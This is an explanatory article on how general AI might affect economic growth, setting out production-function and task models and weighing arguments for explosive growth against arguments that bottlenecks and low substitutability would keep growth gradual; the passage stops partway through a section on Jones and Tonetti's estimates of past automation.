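# Economic disruption from general AI, and whether a post-scarcity economy can be forecast

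## What is being predicted, and the economics needed to follow it

General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Economists have considered the idea since at least 1960, when Herbert Simon predicted that artificial intelligence would soon replace all human labour. His timing was wrong, and most later work on the economics of AI dealt with nearer and smaller effects, but that has changed. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) surveys a growing set of models in which machines can do some, most or all of what workers do. The outcomes range from shrinking economies to unprecedented growth.

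In public debate about general AI, people often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that general AI would end the advantages that established companies hold over their rivals, a possibility that Stuart (2024) raised in *Could Gen AI End Incumbent Firms' Competitive Advantage?*, written for managers. The second is that it would enormously increase total economic output. The third is that nobody can forecast either effect with confidence.

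Each claim can be true without the others. Suppose AI lets two people do the work of a large accounting firm. The firm loses its advantage and its clients pay less, but national output may barely change, because accounting is a small part of it. Output could also grow tenfold while a handful of companies keep a durable advantage because they own all the data centres.

The claim that AI's economic effects cannot be forecast has a weak form, that precise prediction is impossible, and a strong form, that even the rough size of the effects cannot be predicted. Hardly anyone disputes the weak form. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), on the blog Conversable Economist, the economist Timothy Taylor calls precise prediction impossible but still sees strong reasons to expect modest effects for a decade or two. It also matters whether a forecast is conditional, meaning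 that it describes what would follow from a stated event. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, expected US output to stay close to its historical trend up to 2030. They also expected major increases in growth if AI progress turned out exceptionally rapid, a scenario they gave a 14 percent chance. These forecasts are consistent because the second is conditional, but quoting only one of them would be misleading.

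### What counts as general or transformative AI

Definitions of general AI differ in how much capability they require. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) require it to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Even an AI that met this definition would need robots to do nursing, plumbing or bricklaying.

Transformative AI is a term about consequences. It means AI whose economic effect would match or exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, whatever its design, but authors draw the line in different places:

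| Source | What makes AI transformative |
|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek | Machines replace labour closely enough to drive growth on their own |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Machines do every economically valuable task better than people |
| Chatterji and colleagues | AI spreads easily and surpasses human intellect in most domains |
| Davidson, following Ajeya Cotra | AI makes world output grow 20 to 30 percent a year |

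These differences in definition affect the argument. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, takes transformative AI to mean AI that brings very fast growth, so the open question is whether such AI will ever exist. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, define it by what the machines can do, which leaves open whether growth would follow. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also requires the ability to do physical work, though it describes the exact definition as somewhat fuzzy.

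### Output, technique and the production function

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids counting flour twice, once at the mill and again in the bread. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world.

Economists describe how an economy makes its output with a production function. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, gives the standard version, which goes back to Robert Solow in 1957:

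Q = A × f(K, L)

Q is output. K is capital, which includes machines, buildings and software, and L is labour. A is technique, or how much output the economy gets from a given amount of capital and labour. Economists call A total factor productivity, or TFP.

Statisticians can't observe A directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. Say output grows 3 percent in a year, capital 4 percent and labour 1 percent, and workers receive 60 percent of income. Capital then accounts for 1.6 percentage points of growth (0.4 × 4) and labour for 0.6. The remaining 0.8 is TFP growth, which reflects new technology, but also better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms.

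A boom in building data centres can raise GDP and K for years without any rise in A. A forecast of TFP is not directly comparable with one of labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, because better technique also leads to more capital per worker, and this raises labour productivity further. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a collection of estimates, lists a single OECD projection for the United States as 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year of TFP growth and as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

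The labour share is the part of output that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest goes to owners of capital and land. Growth theorists have long treated the share as roughly constant, although in the United States it has been falling for decades. GDN Online reported that it reached 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947.

Basic growth models assume that many identical firms compete and pay each worker and machine what one more of its kind would add to output. If doubling all inputs also doubles output, those payments use up everything the economy produces, and no firm earns anything extra. A competitive advantage, such as a patent, a trusted brand or private data, lets a firm earn more than its rivals for years before they can copy it. Because these models leave out such advantages, they can yield a growth rate of 30 percent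 without showing whether established firms, or incumbents, would survive it. That question needs its own theory and evidence, and past technologies give some reason to treat it separately from growth. The BCG Henderson Institute points out that the steam engine, the electric motor and the personal computer created enormous value, yet seldom gave a lasting advantage to the companies that used them, because nearly every company had to adopt them.

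### Tasks, and how well one thing replaces another

The production function treats labour as a single input. To study automation, economists break work into tasks, some of which machines can do while the rest still need people. The effect of machines taking over more tasks, or getting much better at the tasks they already do, depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution measures this.

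The elasticity of substitution between two inputs is the percentage by which buyers raise the quantity of one relative to the other when its relative price falls 1 percent. It is zero for bicycle frames and wheels. Each bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so a workshop with a thousand frames and twenty wheels can build only ten bicycles, and more frames will not help. The elasticity is infinite for two brands of the same petrol, because drivers buy whichever is cheaper. Most pairs fall in between.

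People spend a smaller share of their budget on a good as it becomes plentiful if the elasticity is below one, and a larger share if it is above one. Trammell and Korinek use food as their example of the first case, which took up far more of people's incomes when it was scarce. Factory goods are an example of the second, because they replaced handmade goods so readily that households spent more of their income on them as they became abundant.

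With that in hand, the task model fits in one line. Let β be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, and suppose machines do all of those and people do the rest:

Y = [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output. K/β is the machine power available for each automated task, and L/(1 − β) the labour available for each remaining one. The exponent ρ is the elasticity in another form: with ε for the elasticity, ρ = (ε − 1)/ε, so it is negative when the elasticity is below one. (At exactly one the formula takes a different shape, in which the quantities multiply together.)

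The effect of more machines on output depends heavily on this number. Suppose machines do half of all tasks, and machine power starts equal to labour and then grows a hundredfold. Output rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1. If it is one half, output slightly less than doubles, and adding more machines can never take it past double. The tasks people still do are then weak links, meaning that output depends on them and an abundance of other work cannot replace them.

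That limit would not hold if the elasticity were higher than it seems, or if β kept rising until hardly any task needed a person. Trammell and Korinek's later survey puts today's elasticity between capital and labour at no more than one. *The Economics of p(doom)* explains that, in that range, adding machines cannot sustain long-run growth unless technology also keeps making labour more effective. If the elasticity is above one, adding machines is enough by itself. But estimates of the elasticity come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work, and they cannot be used to predict how far β will rise. The list of tasks can also change, since past automation came with new tasks that, at least for a time, only people could do.

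### What growth rates mean

Annual growth rates compound, so modest-looking differences between them become very large.

| Growth per year | Years for output to double | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3 percent | 23 | 1.3 |
| 15 percent | 5 | 4.0 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | 13.8 |

US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, enough to make people almost twenty times richer. Jones (2026) takes this stability as a starting point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Davidson follows the series back to 1870 and finds that the Great Depression is the only real exception. Such steady growth is fairly new, since world growth was close to zero before the Industrial Revolution.

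Explosive growth would break with this record. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines the term as growth about ten times faster than today's, and Davidson sets the threshold at world economic growth of 30 percent a year. Some theorists reserve the term for growth whose rate keeps rising. In the most extreme models of this kind, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is physically impossible. Trammell and Korinek treat such a path as one the economy might follow for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short.

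A lasting change in the growth rate is also different from a one-off gain. If AI made every worker 10 percent more productive and then improved no further, growth would be higher while firms adopted it and then return to its old rate. The country would stay richer than it would have been without AI.

Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). This range overstates how much people disagree about any single question. The lowest estimate, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is for US total factor productivity and assumes that AI affects under 5 percent of tasks within ten years. The highest comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI in which machines go on to automate most work. According to Cunningham's summaries,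 the 30 percent is the total growth rate of world output, so AI would add closer to 27 points to the usual 3 percent. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

Even the highest of these numbers is not a forecast of post-scarcity, or hyperabundance, a state in which most goods and services cost so little that price no longer limits ordinary use. Chatterji and colleagues consider something close to this for a single input, in the limiting case where the price of intelligence approaches zero. Cheap intelligence would not by itself make beachfront land cheap, so output could grow very fast while some prices stayed high. GDP is also a poor measure of abundance because it values things at what buyers pay. A service that becomes free can nearly disappear from GDP even as people use more of it. Thirteen of the fourteen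 forecasts in Cunningham's table do not discuss consumer surplus, which is the value people get from a good or service beyond what they pay for it.

### The positions

Those who expect explosive growth argue that once machines can do nearly all work, including research and building more machines, slow growth in the number of workers will no longer limit output. Jones and others who expect bottlenecks answer that the tasks hardest to automate will limit total output, so large gains will come late.

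Some argue that when anyone can rent expert-level intelligence, established firms' know-how will no longer keep rivals out. Others expect the advantage to shift to whoever owns what is still scarce, such as computing power or private data.

Others argue that no one can predict which of these outcomes will occur, because forecasters' models and records all come from an economy without such machines.

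## The case that general AI would bring explosive growth

People who expect explosive growth start from the observation that a country can invest part of its output in more factories, trucks and computers, but cannot produce more workers that way. A rich country's workforce grows slowly however much output rises, so each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less than the one before. Davidson gives the example of laptops, which make people more productive until everyone who can use one has one. After that, more laptops add almost nothing.

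If AI could do a worker's job, savings could buy labour in the way they now buy machines. Growth economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it, which is true of machines today but not of labour. The case for explosive growth mostly describes what would happen if labour became accumulable too.

### Labour that savings can buy

In the simplest version, machines do all the work, including the work of building more machines. Output then depends on capital alone:

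Y = A × K

Here A is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. Suppose the country saves a fraction s of its output and turns it into new capital, while a fraction d of the existing capital wears out. Capital grows by sAK − dK in a year, and dividing by K gives the growth rate of both capital and output:

growth = sA − d

With a saving rate of 0.25, depreciation of 0.05 and annual output per unit of capital (A) of 0.4, the economy grows 5 percent a year. If A doubles to 0.8, it grows 15 percent a year. Growth continues at these rates because each added machine produces as much as the one before. In an ordinary economy, growth from saving alone slows down. If capital earns 40 percent of income and the workforce stays the same size, doubling the capital stock raises output by about a third but doubles the wear and tear. Eventually all saving goes into replacing what wears out, and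 growth stops.

By the same formula, replacing workers would not be enough by itself to produce explosive growth. At the same saving and depreciation rates, 30 percent growth requires an A of 1.4, which means that a machine must produce output worth its own cost in under nine months. According to figures in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, the US economy produced about $20 trillion in 2019 with about $70 trillion of capital, an A of 0.29. If fully automated capital did no better than that, the economy would grow about 2 percent a year, much as it does now. The argument therefore depends on AI workers that are cheap for what they produce, or on an A that keeps rising and raises the growth rate with it.

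Trammell and Korinek, in the 2025 revision of their survey, find that growth accelerates sharply in a wide range of models. An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one is enough to cause this, even if people still do all the research. In nearly all of these models, the labour share falls towards zero because the number of machines grows while the number of people does not.

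They also argue that machines able to do all work would eventually replace human workers even if the machines stopped improving. Wages rise as an economy grows, while the cost of a robot of given ability does not, so at some point the robot becomes cheaper than a worker. This is a good reason to expect full automation some day, if such machines are possible at any price, but we can't use it to predict when.

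Limited natural resources weaken the result without removing it. Machines need land, metals and energy, and if the supply of these is fixed, adding machines brings diminishing returns again. Long-run growth then equals the rate at which technology improves divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that investment cannot increase. Today that share is about two thirds, nearly all of it wages, so a 1 percent annual improvement in technology gives 1.5 percent growth. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If they were the only such input left, the same improvement would give 20 percent growth. But this assumes their share stays at 5 percent as machines multiply. If machines cannot easily substitute for scarce resources, the share rises and growth slows.

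Faster growth of this kind need not raise wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into tasks of differing complexity and let machines take over ever more complex ones. Wages then depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If capital grows fast enough, people concentrate on the remaining tasks with more machines to help them, and their wages rise. If automation is faster, people and machines compete for the same work, and wages can fall even before machines can do every task. Wages can rise for ever only if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. Lecture slides on the model, JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), summarise the general AI scenario as one where output growth accelerates but labour loses the race.

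### What AI workers would cost

Since growth depends on how much AI workers produce for their cost, a forecast of explosive growth needs an estimate of that cost. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote *Explosive growth from AI automation*, attempt one using the price of computing. Their model leaves out technological progress altogether. People and AI systems supply labour, which accounts for 70 percent of production, and savings pay for both AI systems and ordinary capital. Growth passes 30 percent if the cost of an AI worker is below this limit:

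$150,000 × s^(10/7)

By a rough estimate, the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Chips with that much computing power cost about $15,000 at the prices of the time. On these figures, an economy that saved 20 percent of its output, as many Western countries have done, would only just reach explosive growth.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is possible according to the same source, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the formula gives growth of about 6 percent. If chip prices halve every two and a half years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite, they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. But the calculation ignores the chance that huge demand for chips would raise their price. The $15,000 figure also excludes a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a cost of about $100,000 for a single industrial robot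 that does spot welding. For work like nursing or construction, the body could easily cost more than the computing.

Explosive growth might also come as a one-off jump before machines can do everything. Suppose 90 percent of tasks become almost free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. At that elasticity, tasks work like successive stages of a job. Removing nine tenths of the stages makes the job ten times faster, and moving all the workers to the remaining tenth makes it ten times faster again, so output rises a hundredfold. That increase amounts to growth of 58 percent a year if spread over ten years, but only 17 percent a year if spread over thirty.

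Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than their other arguments because it assumes that machines can supply unlimited effort on every automated task. When they wrote, the world's computing hardware could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers. The jump in output also shrinks quickly under less favourable assumptions. For example, output rises eightfold if people still do a quarter of tasks and the elasticity is one third.

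### Research that pays for more research

AI that can do nearly all cognitive work can also do research, which adds a second source of acceleration. Higher output pays for more AI researchers, and their ideas raise output again. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, an unusual property that the economist Paul Romer made central to growth theory. Doubling all the factories and workers doubles output, since the new factories can copy the old ones. If the extra researchers also find better methods, every factory can use them, and output more than doubles.

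Working against this is the fact that ideas get harder to find. A standard way to write both effects is:

growth of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^φ

A is again technique, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technique advances. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the ratio λ/φ at about one third for the US economy. At that ratio, research effort has to grow 3 percent a year to keep technique improving by 1 percent a year.

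The number of human researchers cannot outgrow the population for ever. AI research effort could grow as fast as output, and whether this is fast enough depends on how strongly better technique raises output. Let output be Y = A × K^α, where α is the percentage by which output rises when everything that savings can build increases by 1 percent. Better technique raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. Once capital has caught up, output is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at one half, for example, doubling A quadruples output and so quadruples research effort. Growth speeds up if the extra effort more than makes up for ideas being harder to find, which happens when:

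λ/φ + α > 1

If the two sides are equal, growth is steady. If the sum is below one, growth slows down unless the population keeps rising.

Today α is about one third, so the sum is only about two thirds. Automating research while people still did most other work would therefore not cause a lasting acceleration. If machines did nearly all production as well, α would be close to one and the sum about 1.3. This is why Trammell and Korinek consider automating production a more reliable route to fast growth than automating research. Automating research alone could still cause a temporary boom. They estimate that with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

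The ratio of one third is an average for the whole economy, and the ratio is much higher in the fields that matter most for AI. Trammell and Korinek report a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for the efficiency of AI software. With a ratio above 1, the condition holds whatever the value of α. However, these estimates are calculated as if a field's own researchers produced all of its progress, when some of it came from ideas developed elsewhere or from other inputs.

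Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drop the assumption that all research is alike. Their model has a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive, which here means that its rate keeps rising, if two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns to ideas:

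- Technological feedback runs directly between research sectors. Better software gets more research out of the same chips, including research on chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers to improve the software.
- Economic feedback runs through income. New ideas raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more research.
- Diminishing returns are the φ of the simpler formula, the rate at which each further improvement gets harder to find.

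Automation strengthens both kinds of feedback because research machines benefit from better technology and more money in ways that a fixed number of people cannot. A sector where ideas are hard to find may also speed up if it draws on one where they are easy to find.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years, a point called a singularity, at which the model no longer describes a possible economy.

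The 5 percent figure is surprising because it suggests that AI could set off explosive growth while people still did most of the work outside software. The assumption about software is much stronger. AI companies already use AI to speed up their research, but full automation means that no part of software research depends on a person. Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough, but people who expect weak links to hold growth back doubt this. Another reason for doubt is that the simulation relies on trends from years when people did most of the research and spending on chips rose very fast.

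Trammell and Korinek describe two further ways that automated research could fall short of expectations. Experiments may have to be run one after another, which would limit how much adding researchers helps. Firms may also lose the incentive to invest in innovation, because if innovations came fast enough, each would be replaced before the firm that paid for it could recover what it spent.

### Ten thousand years of accelerating growth

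These models describe an economy that nobody has seen, so in his 2021 report Davidson looks for evidence that the same feedback has operated before. World output grew about 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent by 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took thousands of years, and the second took about five hundred. David Roodman, then a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a simple curve to this record and found that output would become infinite by 2047 if the curve continued.

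Davidson does not take that date as a forecast, because the cause of the acceleration stopped working. For most of history, more output meant more food and therefore more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke in developed countries around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they got richer. Growth in the leading economies then settled at about 2 percent per person. AI workers would restore the loop, since higher output would again lead to more labour. In this account, the steady growth of the last century will last only as long as labour depends on births.

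There is some evidence for the first half of this story, that more people produce more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from each other since about 10,000 BCE. Ranking them by population at the start gives exactly the same order as ranking them by technology in 1500. But five regions is a very small sample, and they differed in other ways. Eurasia, for example, seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

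Most economists who study very long-run growth prefer another explanation, a single jump around the Industrial Revolution. Growth in that period was faster than Roodman's model would have predicted, which supports the jump, but figures for ancient output are too uncertain to settle the matter. A past jump would not rule out another one, but it would weaken the case that accumulable labour causes acceleration. Being far outside experience is not a reason to dismiss 30 percent growth, because 3 percent growth was just as far outside experience in 1400.

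### Obstacles and replies

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 written debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about whether practical obstacles would prevent explosive growth. Matt Clancy is an economist who studies innovation. His main evidence is that machines have been taking over human tasks for more than a century without speeding up growth. Cranes replaced dockworkers and computers replaced human calculators, but the workers moved to other jobs and US growth per person stayed at about 2 percent a year. Explosive growth would require much faster or complete automation.

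Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each did one narrow job and required expensive changes to everything around them, while general AI could take over many jobs at once. He expects enough computing power to automate 90 percent of tasks to arrive no more than a few decades after there is enough for the first 20 percent. This is a good answer to the argument from history, because no earlier technology could replace workers in general. His timeline supports explosive growth less clearly, since even a hundredfold gain in output spread evenly over thirty years is less than 30 percent growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the gains would be uneven. When tasks depend on each other, automating the last few removes the final bottlenecks, so most of the increase in output comes at the end.

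**Regulation.** Drugs need clinical trials, buildings need planning permission, and doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. Clancy expects governments to adapt these rules to AI, but slowly. Besiroglu answers that the cost of training an AI system of a given ability falls by about 60 percent a year, so within ten years hobbyists could afford what only the largest companies can afford today. Stopping them would take surveillance on an unprecedented scale. Governments would also be under great pressure to relax the rules because of the economic rewards. Erdil and Besiroglu note that from the 1780s to the 1840s Britain banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology at home, but smugglers defeated the bans.

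This reply is weak against the rules Clancy has in mind. Cheap training makes it hard to stop people from building AI, but a hobbyist with a powerful model still cannot approve a drug or issue a building permit. The British case also concerns keeping a technology from spreading abroad, not local rules on its use. The point about rewards is better, but Clancy objects that it assumes AI has already become powerful enough to change politics, which might not happen if other obstacles held it back.

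**Slow construction.** Chip factories, power stations and robots take years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in single years, so explosive growth of 30 percent would be only twice China's best rate. But China was catching up by adopting technology and methods already developed elsewhere. They also claim that investment delays of a few years would lower growth only slightly, but their own equations give a larger effect. An economy that would grow 30 percent a year with instant construction would grow about 21 percent if investment took two years on average to become working capital, and about 16 percent if it took five. Those rates would still be extraordinary, but ordinary construction delays could keep growth below the explosive threshold.

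**Energy and materials.** Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth would allow energy use to rise about a thousandfold, and that built-up land could expand about a hundredfold. At 30 percent annual growth, a hundredfold increase takes almost eighteen years, so these limits leave room for a long period of explosive growth even without efficiency gains. This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks physical limits are close, but it does not show how quickly people could build the power stations and transmission lines. Trammell and Korinek report that other inputs replace energy poorly over short periods and more easily over long ones, so an energy shortage would hurt most in the first years of a boom.

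Clancy also asks whether a shortage of materials such as rare earth metals could limit growth. Besiroglu replies that a material can do so only if it is vital, has no substitute even with advanced technology, and is so scarce that its supply cannot grow tenfold. Rare earths probably don't meet these conditions, since they are common in the Earth's crust at low concentrations and extracting more mainly takes energy. But a list of known materials cannot rule out a bottleneck that nobody has thought of. Erdil and Besiroglu use history to make a rough estimate of that risk. One major new bottleneck, population growth, appeared while growth sped up about thirtyfold, which implies a 40 percent chance of meeting another before growth rises tenfold again. They think the true chance is much lower, mainly because today's returns to labour and capital look high enough for growth to accelerate.

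**Limited data.** Much of what people know about their jobs is not written down. Clancy suggests that an AI system might have to learn such a job at the pace of a human apprentice, because the work produces information no faster than that. Besiroglu does not reply directly in the debate, but part of an answer is that AI systems can be copied. If one robot needs three years to learn plumbing, a million others can have the skill the next day. Trammell and Korinek also report that the amount of data AI needs to learn a given ability has halved roughly every year. At that rate, AI would catch up with people in thirteen or fourteen years if people now need about ten thousand times less data, the figure Trammell and Korinek use for illustration.

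Neither point resolves the difficulty when the knowledge does not exist yet. Trammell and Korinek consider whether new technology might depend on information that comes only from running factories, treating patients and selling products. If so, even a very large number of AI researchers would have to wait for the economy to produce that information, and research could not advance much faster than output. Of the main objections, this one has been answered least completely.

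**Time.** Some experiments are slow because crops take a season to grow or a clinical trial has to wait for the disease to run its course. Besiroglu proposes running many experiments at once and replacing others with simulations. Engineers could launch dozens of different rocket designs together, for example, instead of launching one, studying the failure and trying again a year later. Running experiments in parallel would work for some problems, but it helps much less when the result of one experiment determines what the next should test. Simulations are limited by what is already known about the thing they simulate. Clancy calls many of these replies speculative, and the criticism is fair on experiments, because Besiroglu doesn't measure how much time either method would save.

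### How likely the supporters think it is

Even the people who make this case do not treat explosive growth as certain.

| Source | Chance of explosive growth if sufficiently capable AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Davidson | More than one third |
| *Explosive growth from AI automation* | 33 to 66 percent |
| Besiroglu, in the debate | 65 percent, with 25 to 75 percent as a reasonable range |
| Clancy, in the debate | 10 to 20 percent |

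Davidson also puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. That figure accounts for the possibility that sufficiently capable AI never arrives, to which Davidson gave considerable weight in 2021. AI has advanced enough since then that that possibility probably deserves less weight.

Clancy and Besiroglu agree on most of the individual obstacles, and neither thinks any one of them would be decisive, but they differ on how the obstacles combine. Clancy expects them to add up, with materials holding back one industry, regulation another and slow experiments a third. Industries without obstacles might improve explosively, but their products would become cheap and make up a shrinking share of GDP.

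Erdil and Besiroglu judge nine objections separately, giving five of them a 10 to 33 percent chance of preventing explosive growth and the other four a 1 to 10 percent chance. If the nine were independent, the chance that none would prevent it would be between 9 and 57 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu's own range is higher because they think the obstacles are correlated. If very large numbers of AI researchers turned out to be good at solving problems, they would find ways around many obstacles at once, and if not, several obstacles would remain. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much additional intelligence can achieve when it still has to work with existing laws, factories and experiments.

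## The case that bottlenecks would keep growth gradual

Clancy's point that fast-improving industries would make up a shrinking share of GDP goes back to the economist William Baumol, who described the effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Farming and manufacturing have become far more productive, but their share of GDP has shrunk while the share of many slowly improving services has grown. A sector that improves 5 percent a year adds 2 percentage points to growth when it accounts for 40 percent of spending, but only 0.2 points once its share has fallen to 4 percent.

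*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this idea to automation. In one version of its model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so the economy gets closer to full automation without reaching it. Capital's share of income rises as machines do more tasks and falls as the things they make get cheaper. When these two effects balance, output grows at a steady rate. Workers still earn about two thirds of income even when they do very few of the tasks, because those tasks are essential and expensive.

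Bottlenecks would explain how the United States could automate for 150 years while growth per person stayed near 2 percent. They also mean that an economy in which machines do nearly everything can behave very differently from one in which they do everything. Much of the case for gradual growth depends on how long some tasks would still need people.

### What unlimited software would be worth

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti work out how much weak links would limit the gains from AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide all tasks into two groups. Machines become infinitely productive at the first group, which accounted for a share s of all costs before the change. Nothing changes in the second group. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks (the ε of the earlier formula), then:

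output after ÷ output before = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The formula follows from the production function, in which each group contributes its output raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is below one, that power is negative, so the first group's term shrinks to zero as its output goes to infinity. Only the second group's term remains, and it made up 1 − s of the total before the change. Raising 1 − s to the reciprocal power, σ/(σ − 1), gives the formula.

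Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. If σ is one half, the exponent is −1, and unlimited free software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. The table shows output as a multiple of today's for larger groups of tasks and other values of σ. The figures for cognitive work use Jones and Tonetti's assumption that such work accounts for half of all wages, or a third of GDP.

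| σ | Software (2 percent of costs) | Cognitive work (one third) | Half of all tasks | Nine tenths of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 5.1 | 16 | 10,000 |

Economists could therefore agree on exactly what AI will be able to do and still disagree enormously about output. With half of all tasks automated, output doubles if σ is 0.5 and rises sixteenfold if it is 0.8. If σ is low, most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks. At 0.3, output would not triple even if productivity became infinite in nine tenths of the economy, but automating the final tenth as well would remove the limit.

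The gains in the table are also one-off, so their effect on growth depends on how quickly they arrive. A 19 percent gain from cognitive work would add almost 2 percentage points a year if it arrived over ten years, nearly doubling US growth for that decade. If it took forty years, the effect would be hard to notice.

The formula leaves out two things that would make the gains larger. First, it holds the inputs to the remaining tasks fixed, so people who lose their work to machines do nothing else. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do as well there, automating half of all tasks at a σ of 0.5 would quadruple output instead of doubling it. The same assumption explains why the table gives a tenfold increase when 90 percent of tasks become free, while the calculation in the last section gave a hundredfold increase. The actual gain probably lies between the two, since an accountant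 can retrain as an electrician, but not quickly.

Second, the formula keeps the set of automated tasks fixed. Free software would be worth much more than 2 percent of GDP if it helped machines take over other work, such as driving or laboratory research. Jones and Tonetti present the calculation as a warm-up and drop both restrictions in their simulations.

Jones applies the same reasoning to single jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists today and they earn more. Jones argues that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of the job can raise their pay. He expects the opposite where AI takes over every task in a job, as with Uber drivers. The radiologists' case fits his theory, but it would look much the same if hospitals had been slow to adopt the software.

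### What past data show about σ

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Gechert and colleagues reviewed many such studies and found an average elasticity of 0.3, and more recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits on σ. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that machines already do, and also give them some tasks that people used to do. The measured elasticity includes both responses, while σ covers only the first.

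A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. The share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but since 2000 it has fallen to about 3 percent. An elasticity of substitution below one between computing and other inputs would produce this pattern.

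This is good evidence about past computers, which did calculations and stored records while people did nearly everything else. It is weaker evidence about general AI, because if a computer can take over a worker's tasks, some of the income that now goes to wages would go to the computer's owner. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, capital's share of income can rise even when σ is low, as long as machines keep taking over new tasks. The falling share therefore suggests that cheaper computing has not replaced people quickly so far, but it can't show whether that will continue.

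*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes a broader form of this objection. Jones and Tonetti set the numbers in their model to fit several decades of data, but AI may change some of them. For example, AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which ideas become harder to find. Coey admits the evidence for this is still anecdotal.

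The value chosen for σ has also changed. In Jones and Tonetti's slides from early January 2026, it was 0.5, and automating all cognitive work raised output by 50 percent. The March paper used 0.3, which lowered the gain to about 19 percent. According to Conversable Economist, the version of Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* published in the summer also has a gain of 19 percent, but with cognitive work making up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent only if σ is about 0.2. All three values are compatible with published estimates, so the data only loosely constrain σ, the number that matters most to the result.

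### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti first estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks in the past, so that they can predict how fast machines will take over the rest. They study US private business from 1950 to 2023, along with agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. In their model, firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

In this model, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens, because a firm makes the switch when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing a college graduate of 1950 with one of today, both without a computer. Today's graduate would probably not be much better at writing an essay or inverting a matrix.

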